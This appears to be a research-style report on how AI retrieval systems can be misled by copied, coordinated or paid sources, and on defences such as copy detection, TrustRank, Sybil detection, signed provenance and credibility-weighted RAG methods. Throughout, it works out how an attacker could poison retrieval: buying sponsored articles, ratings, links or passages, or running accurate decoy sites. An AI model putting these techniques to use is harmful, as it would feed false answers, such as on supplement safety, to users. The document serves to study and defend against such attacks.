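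In one case, GPT-5.5 read the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. It then had to say which of two other papers came from an independent trial: a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of another trial, ARISE. It correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But in a separate task, where it read the STRIVE report and the later analysis and assessed the evidence as a whole, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

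GPT-5.5 made the same error in every attempt on two other drug treatments, for asthma and kidney disease, when the second paper had a different title and reported different results from the same trial. It correctly treated exact repeats as adding nothing.

Krishna and colleagues then added trial identifiers and told the models to combine evidence by trial. In two new cases, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five attempts to zero, and it still credited independent trials. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made the error every time. The evidence covers only a handful of trials, since repeated attempts at one case aren't separate cases. The main measure was whether the model ticked a box for independent corroboration, which doesn't show how much its confidence in the drug rose.

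*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many people also treat related reports as independent and so react too strongly to retold stories. Most participants had the skills to do the calculation, and drawing their attention to the original signals changed their beliefs considerably. Similarly, GPT-5.5 could identify the relationship between the trials but used it only when prompted. Models that ignore an explicit note about a shared source have a more basic problem.

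### Five readers of one feed

A system can also create false agreement itself by giving the same material to several agents and then counting their conclusions. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, a model selected truthful fragments and arranged them into posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. Five agents separately read the same posts, reported what they thought had happened, and then judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

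In one case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. Three of the five agents concluded that there were 13 hostages, though no post had identified all 13 as hostages.

By majority vote, the agents accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Individual agents had accepted 70.3% on average for open-weight models and 74.4% for proprietary ones, so using five agents protected little more than using one. Another model, which judged the rumours using the five reports and the original posts, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

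The agents all read the same evidence, so adding more agents couldn't supply what was missing from it. The experiment doesn't show how much the agents' agreement swayed the judge, because the judge also read the posts and could have been misled by them directly.

### What live search leaves out

A model's release date doesn't reliably predict how well it handles copied sources. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did far better in the puzzles than the older models did with reprinted news, but Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are also recent, both made large errors. Shao and colleagues ran those two with reasoning switched off, which may explain much of the gap. In the combined test by Zhang and colleagues, the independence of sources affected the choices of GPT-5.4 much more than those of the newer GPT-6 Sol.

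The best results also depend on the puzzles stating how reliable the reports are and how strongly their errors are related. Search engines don't normally provide this information. In a follow-up on 998 of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues described the dependence with one of four verbal levels instead of exact figures. Opus then gave almost exactly the right probability in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 with the figures. Exact answers can't be expected from a verbal description, but a model reading the web usually doesn't get even a verbal description of how sources are related.

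Medicine is a partial exception, because many papers give a trial's registration number, which a system could use to group papers on the same trial. For news, the test on real articles by Metales and colleagues is closer to live conditions, since the detectors had to find the copies from the text alone. However, the judge read only the outlet's name and the inserted claim, without the context and qualifications that real articles include.

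Another option is to train models to tell copies from confirmation themselves. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to keep its answer when someone merely relays an earlier report and to change it when new evidence arrives. The training data records who relayed what, but the model would still need to find that history itself when it reads the web.

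## How can copying and coordination between sources be detected?

A retrieval system must identify related sources before it can discount them, and publishers seldom disclose these relationships. Comparing texts exposes reprints and many rewrites, but reports on a single claim aren't enough to show whether they share an origin. The system needs other evidence, such as mistakes that sources share across many questions, links between the sources, how their accounts behave, and records of who owns and pays them.

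These methods can catch copiers and clumsy spammers. They do much worse against a company that pays real authors to write separate articles.

### Shared mistakes

Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree when they are right but rarely make the same mistake. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) bases its test for copying on this difference.

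Suppose each question has 100 possible wrong answers, all equally likely. A source that answers for itself is wrong 20% of the time, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. For each question, the possibilities are:

| Answers from the two sources | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
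| Same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

For two independent sources to give the same false answer, both must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.04, and they must also choose the same one of 100 wrong answers. A copier only has to copy a mistake, which happens on 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of questions. The general formulas are:

ratio for a shared false answer = 1 − copy rate + copy rate × number of wrong answers / error rate

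ratio for a shared true answer = 1 − copy rate + copy rate / (1 − error rate)

Suppose we start with a 20% probability of copying, or odds of 1 to 4. The sources share eight true answers and one false one, and differ on a tenth question. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each question gives 1/4 × 1.2⁸ × 400 × 0.2, or about 86 to 1 in favour of copying.

The test is much weaker for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a supplement is safe with blood thinners. Two sources that are both wrong must give the same answer, so a shared false answer favours copying by only 4.2 to 1. (The original model assumes more than one wrong answer, but the formula still works with only one.) The same ten answers would leave the odds at about 0.9 to 1. A system could strengthen the test by comparing details that can be wrong in many ways, such as a dose or the date of a trial.

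Detecting copying from shared mistakes also requires knowing which answers are false. Dong and colleagues estimate the truth and the copying together, in a loop. In their example, five sources name the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third. A majority vote gets three of the employers wrong. In the first round, the program assigns an 87% probability of copying even to the two sources outside this group, because they share three answers. Once the program has provisional answers that count those three as true, the probability falls to 18%, while it stays above 95% for the copiers. The program must check for copying from the first round because a much-copied source could otherwise win the early votes, and the program would then treat the mistakes it shares with its copiers as true.

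Accuracy can show which of two sources copied the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) explain in *Data Fusion* that a source is probably the copier if the answers it shares with the other source are much more or less accurate than its answers overall. For example, suppose one site is right 60% of the time and another is right 90% of the time. If 90% of the answers they share are right, the less accurate site probably copied them.

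A copier may still check some answers or add its own, so the 2009 method reduces its vote without removing it. The program goes through the sources that agree and multiplies each one's vote by this factor for every source it has already counted:

1 − copy rate × probability of copying

If three sources agree, each pair has a 40% probability of copying, and the copy rate is 80%, the sources get 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes, or 2.14 in total.

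The researchers tried the method on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. A majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of them, and discounting probable copies raised this to 83%. Also weighting the bookshops by accuracy raised it to 87%, but weighting by accuracy without looking for copies gave only 79%. The study doesn't report an error rate for the copy detection itself, so we don't know how many of the 508 pairs of bookshops the method flagged had really copied.

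Li and colleagues point out that the test becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. If the original is wrong 1% of the time, a site that copies 80% of its answers will repeat a mistake on only one question in 125, and the first mistake they share might harm a user.

### Spreading trust from known good sites

Links provide evidence about a site even if it has answered only one question. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, start from a few sites that a person has checked and let trust flow along their links. They assume that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Each site divides its trust among the sites it links to, and some is lost at every step:

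trust = 0.85 × sum of (linking site's trust / its number of links) + 0.15 × starting trust

TrustRank gives starting trust only to checked sites. For a test on 31 million sites, the researchers examined 1,250 candidates for this starting set and chose 178, each with an identifiable organisation controlling its content. They then compared TrustRank with PageRank, which counts links without a checked starting set, by dividing the sites into 20 groups by each score. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups had virtually none.

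TrustRank can underrate obscure honest sites and overrate bad sites that obtain a link from a good site. In the paper's seven-page example, two pages have been checked and are trusted. One of them links to a bad page, which scores 0.13, while a good page elsewhere scores 0.12. Another good page scores 0 because no page links to it. On the real web, more than a third of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank couldn't separate the good ones from the bad.

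If a supplement seller can buy a link from a trusted health site, the assumption behind the method fails. Suppose the health site has a trust score of 100 and links to 20 sites. Each linked site gets 0.85 × 100 / 20, or 4.25 points, whether it earned the link or paid for it. A sponsored article is even harder to handle, because it appears on the trusted site itself and benefits from its full score.

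EigenTrust applies the same idea to file-sharing networks, where members rate one another after each download. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, weight each rating by the rater's own trust. In every round, some trust returns to a few members chosen in advance, which stops a group from raising its scores just by rating its own members highly. In simulations where 40% of members were malicious, the share of bad downloads fell from about 87% to 10%. Honest members' mistakes alone would have made 5% of downloads bad.

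Malicious members did better when they divided the work. Some supplied only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for others who supplied only bad ones. With 500 good uploads, the group could cause about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 when each member supplied both kinds. On the web, a company could similarly run an accurate health site and use its links to promote a dishonest one, and checking the accurate site's articles would reveal nothing wrong.

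### The ties that fake accounts need

One person can create thousands of accounts, but where both sides must accept a friendship, an account can connect to an honest user only if that user agrees. Many methods for finding Sybil identities therefore look for a large group of accounts with only a few ties to the rest of the network. Researchers call the ties between fake and honest accounts "attack edges."

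Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008), in *SybilLimit*, use random walks, which move from account to account along randomly chosen ties. If there are few attack edges, a short walk from an honest account will usually stay among honest accounts:

chance of crossing an attack edge ≤ attack edges × steps / honest accounts

SybilLimit detects fake accounts by taking random walks along the links between accounts in a social network. Roughly speaking, one account accepts another if their walks meet. Walks from honest accounts rarely reach fake ones when few links, called attack edges, connect the two groups. With a million honest accounts and 1,000 attack edges, a 20-step walk from a randomly chosen honest account has at most a 2% chance of crossing an attack edge. In a simulated network of a million honest users, SybilLimit accepted about ten fake accounts per attack edge, however many the attacker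 created. An earlier version of the method, SybilGuard, had accepted nearly 2,000 per attack edge.

An attacker would need almost 100,000 attack edges (ties between fake and honest accounts) for the accepted fakes to outnumber honest users, which would cost about $100,000 at $1 per tie. But a supplement seller only needs to dominate the search results on one question. If seven accounts are enough for that, a single $1 tie could get them all accepted.

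Fake accounts can gain ties to ordinary users cheaply. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network. Only 20% had a tie to another fake account. Some detection methods look for groups with many internal ties and few ties to ordinary users, but the largest connected group of fake accounts had about 135,000 internal ties and 9.8 million to ordinary users. The fake accounts often used photos of attractive young people and sent requests to popular users. Ordinary users accepted 26% of their requests, and one program for managing such accounts cost $37.

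Other networks may be harder for fake accounts to enter. *SybilBlind* (2018) cites evidence of relatively few attack edges (links between fake and real accounts) on Tuenti, a Spanish social network. It also suggests that platforms could discount weak ties by checking how often people interact or by asking them to rate their friends. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, improved several detectors by first identifying which users tend to refuse requests from fake accounts. But a company can pay real people, whose ties are genuine. According to *Social Turing Tests* (2012), some attackers were already paying users to create profiles that got past the detectors.

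### Traces of coordination

On Renren, behaviour identified fake accounts more reliably than their ties to one another did. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 fake accounts with 1,000 real ones. The fakes sent far more friend requests, had more of them refused, and had friends who rarely knew each other. A simple rule based on these differences caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real accounts. Renren used a version of the detector to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

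Half of the accounts in the test were fake. On a platform where only 1% are fake, the same rule would flag about 99 fakes and 50 real accounts out of every 10,000, so a third of the flagged accounts would be real. The rule may also be less accurate on new kinds of fakes, since Renren had already caught the ones in the test by other means. It relies on friend requests, so it could not detect a paid blogger who sends none.

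Timing is another clue, but its strength depends on what else was happening. Suppose half of all pairs of coordinated articles appear within an hour of each other. Two unrelated articles published at random times in a year have about a 1 in 4,400 chance of appearing that close together, so the coincidence favours coordination by about 2,200 to 1. On the day a major trial reports its results, perhaps 10% of unrelated pairs will appear within an hour of each other, and the ratio falls to 5 to 1. A payer can also easily avoid this check by spreading the articles over several weeks.

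Sites that look unrelated can be linked by a shared internet address, advertising account or visitor-tracking code. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe a page with links to thousands of host names that all lead to one address. They consider this an obvious sign of spam, but give no error rate for it. A shared address is weak evidence on its own, because hosting companies put many unrelated customers on the same one.

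Common ownership is easier to interpret when a company register or a site's legal notice reveals it. But two newspapers with one owner may have separate newsrooms, and an owner's name doesn't show who paid for a particular article. Account histories can expose a sudden change of subject or a shared source of money, as with the reviewers on Ethereum. Someone buying old accounts can avoid a visible change of subject by choosing ones that already cover health.

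All these clues can mislead, so a system should be careful about discarding flagged sources. Even when sources really are related, counting each group only once can throw away evidence, as Shao and colleagues showed with their puzzles.

### What a signature can prove

A system can check a signed record of a file's origin instead of inferring where the file came from. The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Software that follows the standard attaches a record of how someone made and edited a file, such as a photo. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the signer's public certificate, and if the content is changed later, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

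A valid signature is good evidence of who issued a file and what editing history they vouched for. Signatures would make it harder to pass off a fake news site's photos as the work of a real newspaper. But people can remove signatures, and many honest publishers don't sign their files, so a missing signature is weak evidence of deception.

A signature doesn't show that the content is true. A supplement seller can sign a false safety claim or a genuine photo of a forged laboratory report. A signature also doesn't show that two issuers are unconnected. If the seller pays two publishers that have separate certificates, both signatures will be valid and neither will reveal the payment.

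Signed records are more useful for showing that sources are related. If the records of ten articles lead back to one laboratory report, a system can avoid treating the articles as ten separate observations. It still can't determine how much weight they deserve together. Bara explains that authenticated provenance can identify a shared source of evidence, but not how strongly the reports' errors depend on one another.

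### Paid authors who copy nothing

The hardest coordinated sources to detect are paid authors who do their own writing. They can use different hosts and publish months apart, because they only need to give the answer the payer wants.

Simulations by Dong and colleagues give some idea of how few such sources an attacker needs to get one wrong answer accepted against 25 other sources, only five of them independent. When the false sources copied all their other answers from one another, even 1,000 of them failed. When they copied only half and chose the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their other answers from a member of the group that was always right on those questions. Falsifying five answers at once took more than 700 of these mostly accurate sources, but the supplement seller needs to falsify only one.

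Information from outside the articles could expose the arrangement, and payment disclosures are the most direct kind. US rules require people who endorse a product to say whether the seller paid them, and the government's Open Payments database lists payments from drug and device makers to doctors. The database generally doesn't cover supplement makers, and authors don't always obey the disclosure rules. Still, if two of seven bloggers disclose payments from the seller, we know it buys coverage, and we should be less confident that the other five are independent. A system that discounts only the two who disclosed would give bloggers a reason to hide payments.

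Ownership records can help when a payer works through companies it controls. They might show that the seller owns the agency that commissioned three of the articles. They won't show a payment to an independent blogger, which might appear only in bank records, a contract or a leaked email. A retrieval system usually can't get these, but a regulator, court or journalist sometimes can, and the system could use what they publish.

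A system with enough past reviews can look for possible coordination by checking whether sources disagree less often than expected. Suppose two bloggers are each right about 80% of products and normally judge them independently. They should disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of products. If they agree on all 12 products from one company, the chance of that happening independently is 0.68¹², or about 1%. If paid bloggers would always agree, this result is about 100 times as likely with coordination as without it.

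This test works without knowing whether the products are any good, but it is weaker when they are easy to judge. If each blogger judges 95% of this company's products correctly, two independent bloggers will agree on all 12 about 30% of the time, and the ratio falls to 3.3. The company can also weaken the test by paying one of the bloggers to criticise a product it hardly sells.

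## How well do existing source-weighting methods work, and against which attackers?

Existing methods account for unreliable or related sources when the retrieval system ranks pages, when the model reads them, or when a program combines several answers. In published tests, these methods recover much of the accuracy lost to planted falsehoods when given correct credibility scores. They usually do worse when they have to produce the scores themselves.

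Few of these tests include an adaptive attacker, who knows the method and buys whatever signals it rewards. Most use a fixed set of false documents written by a language model. Good results therefore show that a method can handle ordinary misinformation. How well it would resist a source that buys credibility depends mostly on which signals the source would have to buy.

### Ranking pages by credibility

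The simplest method gives each type of source a fixed weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that the spread between the weights matters. On four test queries, 50% of the top five documents were relevant without weights, 55% with weights that differed by at most 0.25, and 80% with the standard weights, which differ by up to 0.65. A wider spread did not improve the result further.

All ten misleading documents in their test carried low-weight labels, either AI-generated or user-generated. A paying source would get a better label. A misleading article with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.24 as AI-generated text, but 0.60 as a sponsored article on an established news site, where the weight is 0.75. The sponsored version outranks a government page with a similarity of 0.6, which scores 0.54. The researchers leave a proper test of false labels to future work.

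An optional step in the same method raises a page's weight if similar pages have high weights:

adjusted weight = own weight + 0.1 × sum of (similarity × weight) over the three most similar pages

This formula raises an AI-generated page's score from 0.30 to 0.54 if the page imitates three government pages with a similarity of 0.9 to each. The step had little effect on the researchers' 120 documents, but they didn't test deliberate imitation.

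Ratings of individual publishers are more precise than weights for types of source. Ge and colleagues conclude that such ratings can significantly improve fact-checking if a system uses them effectively, although the gains for LLaMA-3.1 described earlier were small. Their comparison used CONFACT, a dataset they built from 3,180 fact-checked claims. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, collected the top ten Google results for it, and used GPT-4 to classify each page as supporting or refuting the claim. They kept only the claims with pages on both sides. One was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency repeated the story, while the BBC reported that Pogba called it fake and would take legal action.

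The ratings came from experts at the website Media Bias/Fact Check, so a publisher can't get a good one just by looking professional. A professional look may sway ordinary readers more. The study's annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that the website had flagged as unreliable.

Many publishers have no expert rating, so Ge and colleagues had a language model search Google for information about each of these publishers and summarise its reputation. A supplement seller could influence this summary by paying for favourable articles about its own site.

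Users are another possible source of ratings. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe TrustPropRAG, which spreads user feedback from a few documents to the rest of a collection. A program links documents that share a source or support each other, and documents that contradict each other. It then chooses trust scores between 0 and 1 that minimise the sum of three penalties:

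for each supporting pair: confidence in the link × (difference between the two trust scores)²

for each contradicting pair: confidence in the link × (sum of the two trust scores − 1)²

for each rated document: (trust score − rating)²

Suppose two paid pages say the supplement is safe with blood thinners, one honest page says it isn't, and every link has a confidence of 1. The program gives documents with more support a higher starting score, so the paid pages start ahead. Without feedback, nothing in the formula reverses this. A single feedback rating of 1 for the honest page raises its trust to 1 and lowers that of both paid pages to 0. But the seller can buy ratings too. If each paid page also receives a 1, the best solution gives the paid pages a trust of 0.75 and the honest page 0.5.

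Li and Chen tested the method on three sets of questions, with planted contradictions for half of the questions and ratings for 30% of the documents. The share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. Accuracy was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. In one comparison, the system answered 49% of questions correctly when it spread the ratings to unrated documents, compared with 36% when it used the same ratings only for the rated documents.

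TrustPropRAG still helped when 40% of the ratings were wrong, but these errors were random, whereas a seller would buy ratings for the few pages that affect its sales. In two of the three question sets, the researchers also simulated the sources, and no simulated source published both factual and planted documents. These sets therefore didn't test a case like the supplement site with 199 accurate articles and one false one, even though the links between documents from one source would help that site's false article most.

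### Changing how the model reads

A page that gets through the ranking can still lose influence as the model reads it. Language models use attention, a calculation of how much each word affects the processing of later words. Components called attention heads perform many of these calculations in parallel. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the attention that some heads give to documents with low credibility scores.

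To find the right heads, they take 100 questions that come with a planted document. For each head, they measure how much less likely the wrong answer becomes when that head ignores the planted document. They then modify the heads with the largest effects. For each new question, the program rescales the credibility scores and multiplies the attention to each document by the result:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

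The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly:

| Documents and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Four genuine documents | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| One planted document added, no protection | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| CrAM with ideal scores | 36.9 | 64.4 |
| CrAM with scores from GPT-3.5 | 30.7 | 62.2 |
| Dropping documents with low GPT-3.5 scores | 26.6 | 57.7 |
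| Stating the GPT-3.5 scores in the prompt | 24.2 | 49.5 |

The ideal scores were 10 for every genuine document and 1 for every planted one, so they identified exactly which documents were planted. With these scores, CrAM sometimes did better than the model did with no planted documents. Deng and colleagues think this is because the planted texts often named the right answer in order to deny it. For example, a text claiming that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics contains the correct name.

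The results with GPT-3.5's scores are more realistic and still good. But the rescaling makes CrAM very sensitive to small differences. If three pages score 8, 9 and 10, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the modified heads give no attention to a page that scored 8 out of 10. If only two pages compete, a seller can reduce the honest page's rescaled score to 0 by scoring just one point higher. Better writing might be enough to gain that point, since GPT-3.5 scores the document itself.

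Training a model to use credibility scores is an alternative to modifying its attention. CAG, a version of Llama2-13B trained this way, did worse than CrAM on the same base model, whether there were one, two or three planted documents.

Training can also teach a model when to trust retrieved text over its own memory. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) sorts training questions into four groups, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved text contains it. If neither is true, the model learns to say "I don't know", and even a correct guess counts as a bad response.

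During training, the program estimates how strongly the model's memory and the retrieved text each indicate that the question has a supported answer. It then measures the conflict between them:

conflict = (supported by memory × unsupported by text) + (unsupported by memory × supported by text)

Suppose the estimates for memory are 0.7 supported, 0.1 unsupported and 0.2 uncertain, and those for the text are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The conflict is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. Training gives more weight to high-conflict examples if the estimate for the text is fairly certain.

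Shin and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on the combined quality of their answers and refusals. ERA raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 0.604, compared with 0.524 for the best competing method, and Qwen3-8B's to 0.545, compared with 0.465. Even with ERA, Qwen3-8B refused only 40.8% of the questions it should have.

ERA doesn't use information about who wrote the text. When the text contains a correct answer that the model can't produce on its own, the training rewards the model for following the text. A paid page about a new supplement creates a very similar situation, except that the answer on the page is false.

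A system can also judge each statement on its merits, whoever published it. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to break documents into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A second model rates each statement from 0 to 10, based on whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is true. The program then ranks the statements by:

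score = 0.4 × relevance to the question + 0.6 × credibility

ReliableRAG links high-scoring statements into chains of reasoning and answers from those. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, one planted document per question reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 19.3%. ReliableRAG raised accuracy to 53.4% with ideal credibility scores, but only to 40.3% with model-generated scores. Dropping documents with low model-generated scores gave 38.6%. ReliableRAG's lead over dropping documents was larger on two other question sets, at 6.5 and 4.2 points.

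Links, badges and bought domains don't affect these ratings. But the rating model relies almost entirely on what it learned in training. That may be enough to detect a false claim about Einstein, but the training data doesn't cover a supplement released last month, so its seller only has to make a plausible claim.

### Combining answers from separate sources

Instead of adjusting how a model reads a mixture of pages, a system can take a weighted vote over answers from separate sources, as Hwang and colleagues do in the method they call RA-RAG. To estimate reliability, the program writes questions based on the sources' documents and has the model answer each one from each source separately. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answer, leaving out cases where it had no answer. The program converts this into a voting weight, takes the vote again, and repeats:

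weight = N × reliability − 1

N is the largest possible number of different answers, which by default is the number of sources. The choice of N can change which answer wins. In the earlier example of three careless sources and five yes-or-no questions, A sided with the majority on four questions, and B and C on three each, so their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. With the default N = 3, the weights are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8, and B and C's answer to question 5 wins by 1.6 to 1.4. But yes-or-no questions have only two possible answers. With N = 2, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and A's answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

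Neither setting helps if a company pays B and C to lie on question 5 and answer the others correctly. B and C then each get a reliability of 1 and easily outvote A on question 5.

In the main test of hostile sources, nine sources covered a set of general questions. Good sources had a 90% chance of giving true information, and bad ones had a 10% chance. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly, including with RobustRAG, a method discussed below:

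| Bad sources out of nine | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | 74 | 72 | 67 | 56 |
| One equal vote per source | 74 | 69 | 56 | 33 |
| RobustRAG | 68 | 54 | 37 | 20 |
| Standard retrieval | 61 | 50 | 41 | 29 |

RA-RAG did about as well as a version that was given the sources' true reliabilities. It could cope with seven bad sources out of nine because each bad source chose at random from nine wrong answers. When two good sources covered the same question, both were right about 81% of the time, while two bad sources gave the same answer only about 10% of the time. The good sources therefore stood out because they agreed with each other. But seven sources working for one company would give the same wrong answer, and if they did so on most questions, RA-RAG would rate them as the most reliable.

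The program also has to avoid crediting sources for answers the model can give without them. When Llama3-8B received only irrelevant documents, it still gave the right answer 26% of the time. RA-RAG checks whether a source's documents support the answer and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", which reduced that rate to 4%.

Querying every source would take a lot of computation, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source, works down its list, and stops once four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But it also makes an attack cheaper, because a seller might only have to buy three respected sites that rank among the first four, instead of outvoting 1,000 sources.

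The estimates were reasonably accurate for real sources. Using Google News, the program estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, while fact-checks of their statements gave 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to do worse on specialised topics, which have few other sources to compare. They also warn that a reliable source can suddenly start spreading falsehoods, for instance after someone hacks its account. A sale to a dishonest owner could have the same effect.

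Wu proposes replacing hand-set voting weights with likelihood ratios. For each source, a language model outputs the claim the source supports, a reliability category, a reason and the origin of the material. A separate program then adds up the log-odds and discounts groups of related sources.

The difference matters when many weak sources compete with a strong one. Suppose weak sources assert a claim 55% of the time when it is true and 35% when it is false, while a strong source does so 95% and 5% of the time. Four weak sources together multiply the odds of the claim they assert by about 6, while the strong source multiplies the odds of its claim by 19. With hand-set weights of 0.3 and 1.0, similar to those in Wu's own system, the weak sources would instead outweigh the strong one, 1.2 to 1.0. A seller could exploit this by buying four cheap posts.

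Simple vote counts also ignore sources that considered a claim and didn't assert it. Suppose a claim starts at 20%, and each source asserts it 90% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false. If two out of three sources assert the claim, its probability rises to 39%. If two out of six do, it falls to 0.1%. A rule that accepts any claim with two supporters would accept it in both cases. Wu cautions that this doesn't apply directly to web search, because a page the search engine never returned doesn't count as having considered the claim.

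Wu derived the new rule but never ran it. The system that produced the paper's results uses hand-set weights on one company's private data, and the main comparison of reading methods covers only 33 cases. The reliability categories would be easy to game on the web. They depend on whether a text is long enough and whether the model can find a good reason in it, so a paid author can qualify by writing a long, well-argued article. The discount for related sources works only if the program can identify them, and paid authors can hide their connections.

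### Guarantees against a limited number of bad passages

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a certain size, including attacks that no one has thought to test. Hwang and colleagues describe RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, as the first such defence for retrieval-augmented models. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and a program combines the answers using the keywords they share. Because the model never reads the passages together, instructions in a planted passage can't change how it treats the others.

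A simple vote shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose an attacker replaces m of the retrieved passages. Each replacement can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to a rival, so it reduces the lead by at most two. The result can't change if:

lead before the attack > 2 × m

Suppose eight of ten passages support the right answer and one supports a rival. If the attacker replaces three passages, the right answer still wins at least 5 to 4, whatever the new passages contain. If the attacker replaces four, the rival can win 5 to 4. Even if all ten passages originally supported the right answer, the guarantee would cover only four replacements, because five could produce a tie.

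This protection holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the system works, because the proof assumes a limit only on how many passages the attacker controls, not on their text. An attacker who controls most of the retrieved passages can win any vote, and the program cannot detect that the limit has been exceeded. The guarantee also protects only the answer the system would have given without the attack. That answer may be wrong, and in a data void there may be no honest answer to protect.

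The limit on passages is a weak point when posts are for sale. The vendor published 13 posts for $14, which would be enough to fill all ten places, although getting them all retrieved is harder. A limit on the number of payers would be more useful, but the program would then need data on who paid for each passage.

In the test with nine sources, RobustRAG's accuracy fell from 68% with one bad source to 20% with seven, below the 25% the same model got without retrieval. RobustRAG also did worse than giving each source an equal vote. One likely reason is that it took the ten most relevant passages from all the sources together. Each source had up to three documents on a question, so some sources could influence the result more than others.

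ReliabilityRAG (Shen et al., 2025) also looks for contradictions. Li and Chen describe it as selecting the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another, then combining answers by keyword. In their tests, it came within 3 to 11 points of TrustPropRAG without using any ratings. But paid sources can easily avoid contradicting one another. In the supplement example, if all nine pages counted equally, the seven that say "yes" would form the largest consistent set, and the program would drop the two that say "no".

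### What an attacker would have to buy

The table compares the methods by where their credibility scores come from and how a paying attacker could get around them.

| Method | Origin of the credibility score | Can a payer buy it? | Does it model dependence between sources? | Tested against an adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by source type | Set by hand | Yes, with a sponsored article on a better-rated type of site | No | No |
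| Publisher ratings in CONFACT | Experts, or a model's web search for unrated publishers | Expert ratings are hard to buy; paid coverage could influence the rest | No | No, but the misleading pages were real |
| TrustPropRAG | User feedback, spread through links between documents | Yes, with bought feedback and agreeing pages | It links documents from one source, but also counts agreement as support | No, only random errors in feedback |
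| CrAM | Supplied from outside, by an answer key or GPT-3.5 in the tests | Possibly, with writing that the scoring model finds credible | No | No |
| ERA | None for sources; the model learns to judge whether text supports an answer | No score to buy, but a clear false answer may be enough | No | No |
| ReliableRAG | A model's rating of each statement | Not directly, but a plausible false claim can score well | No | No |
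| RA-RAG | Agreement with other sources on many questions | Yes, with sites that are accurate on other subjects | No | No, the bad sources erred independently |
| Wu's log-odds rule | Error rates for categories based on length and stated reasons | Yes, with long, well-argued articles | Yes, if it knows which sources are related | No, Wu never ran the rule |
| RobustRAG | None; it assumes that most passages are honest | No score to buy, but a payer can buy passages | No | The guarantee covers any attack below its limit |
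| ReliabilityRAG | Consistency between documents | Yes, with pages that agree | No | Not in the comparison by Li and Chen |

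## How would a complete weighting rule work, and whom would it disadvantage?

A more complete weighting rule would group the pages that share an origin and judge how far to trust each group on the claim. It would then multiply the groups' likelihood ratios and choose an action that suits the stakes. In the supplement example, such a rule reverses the majority's answer. But it disadvantages honest sites that nobody knows yet, and it gives power to whoever sets its numbers.

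### The supplement question, worked through

All the numbers in this example are assumed, including the even starting odds. If each of the nine pages gets an equal vote and is right 70% of the time, together they multiply the odds that the supplement is safe with blood thinners by about 69, as calculated earlier. The probability that it is safe is then 0.99.

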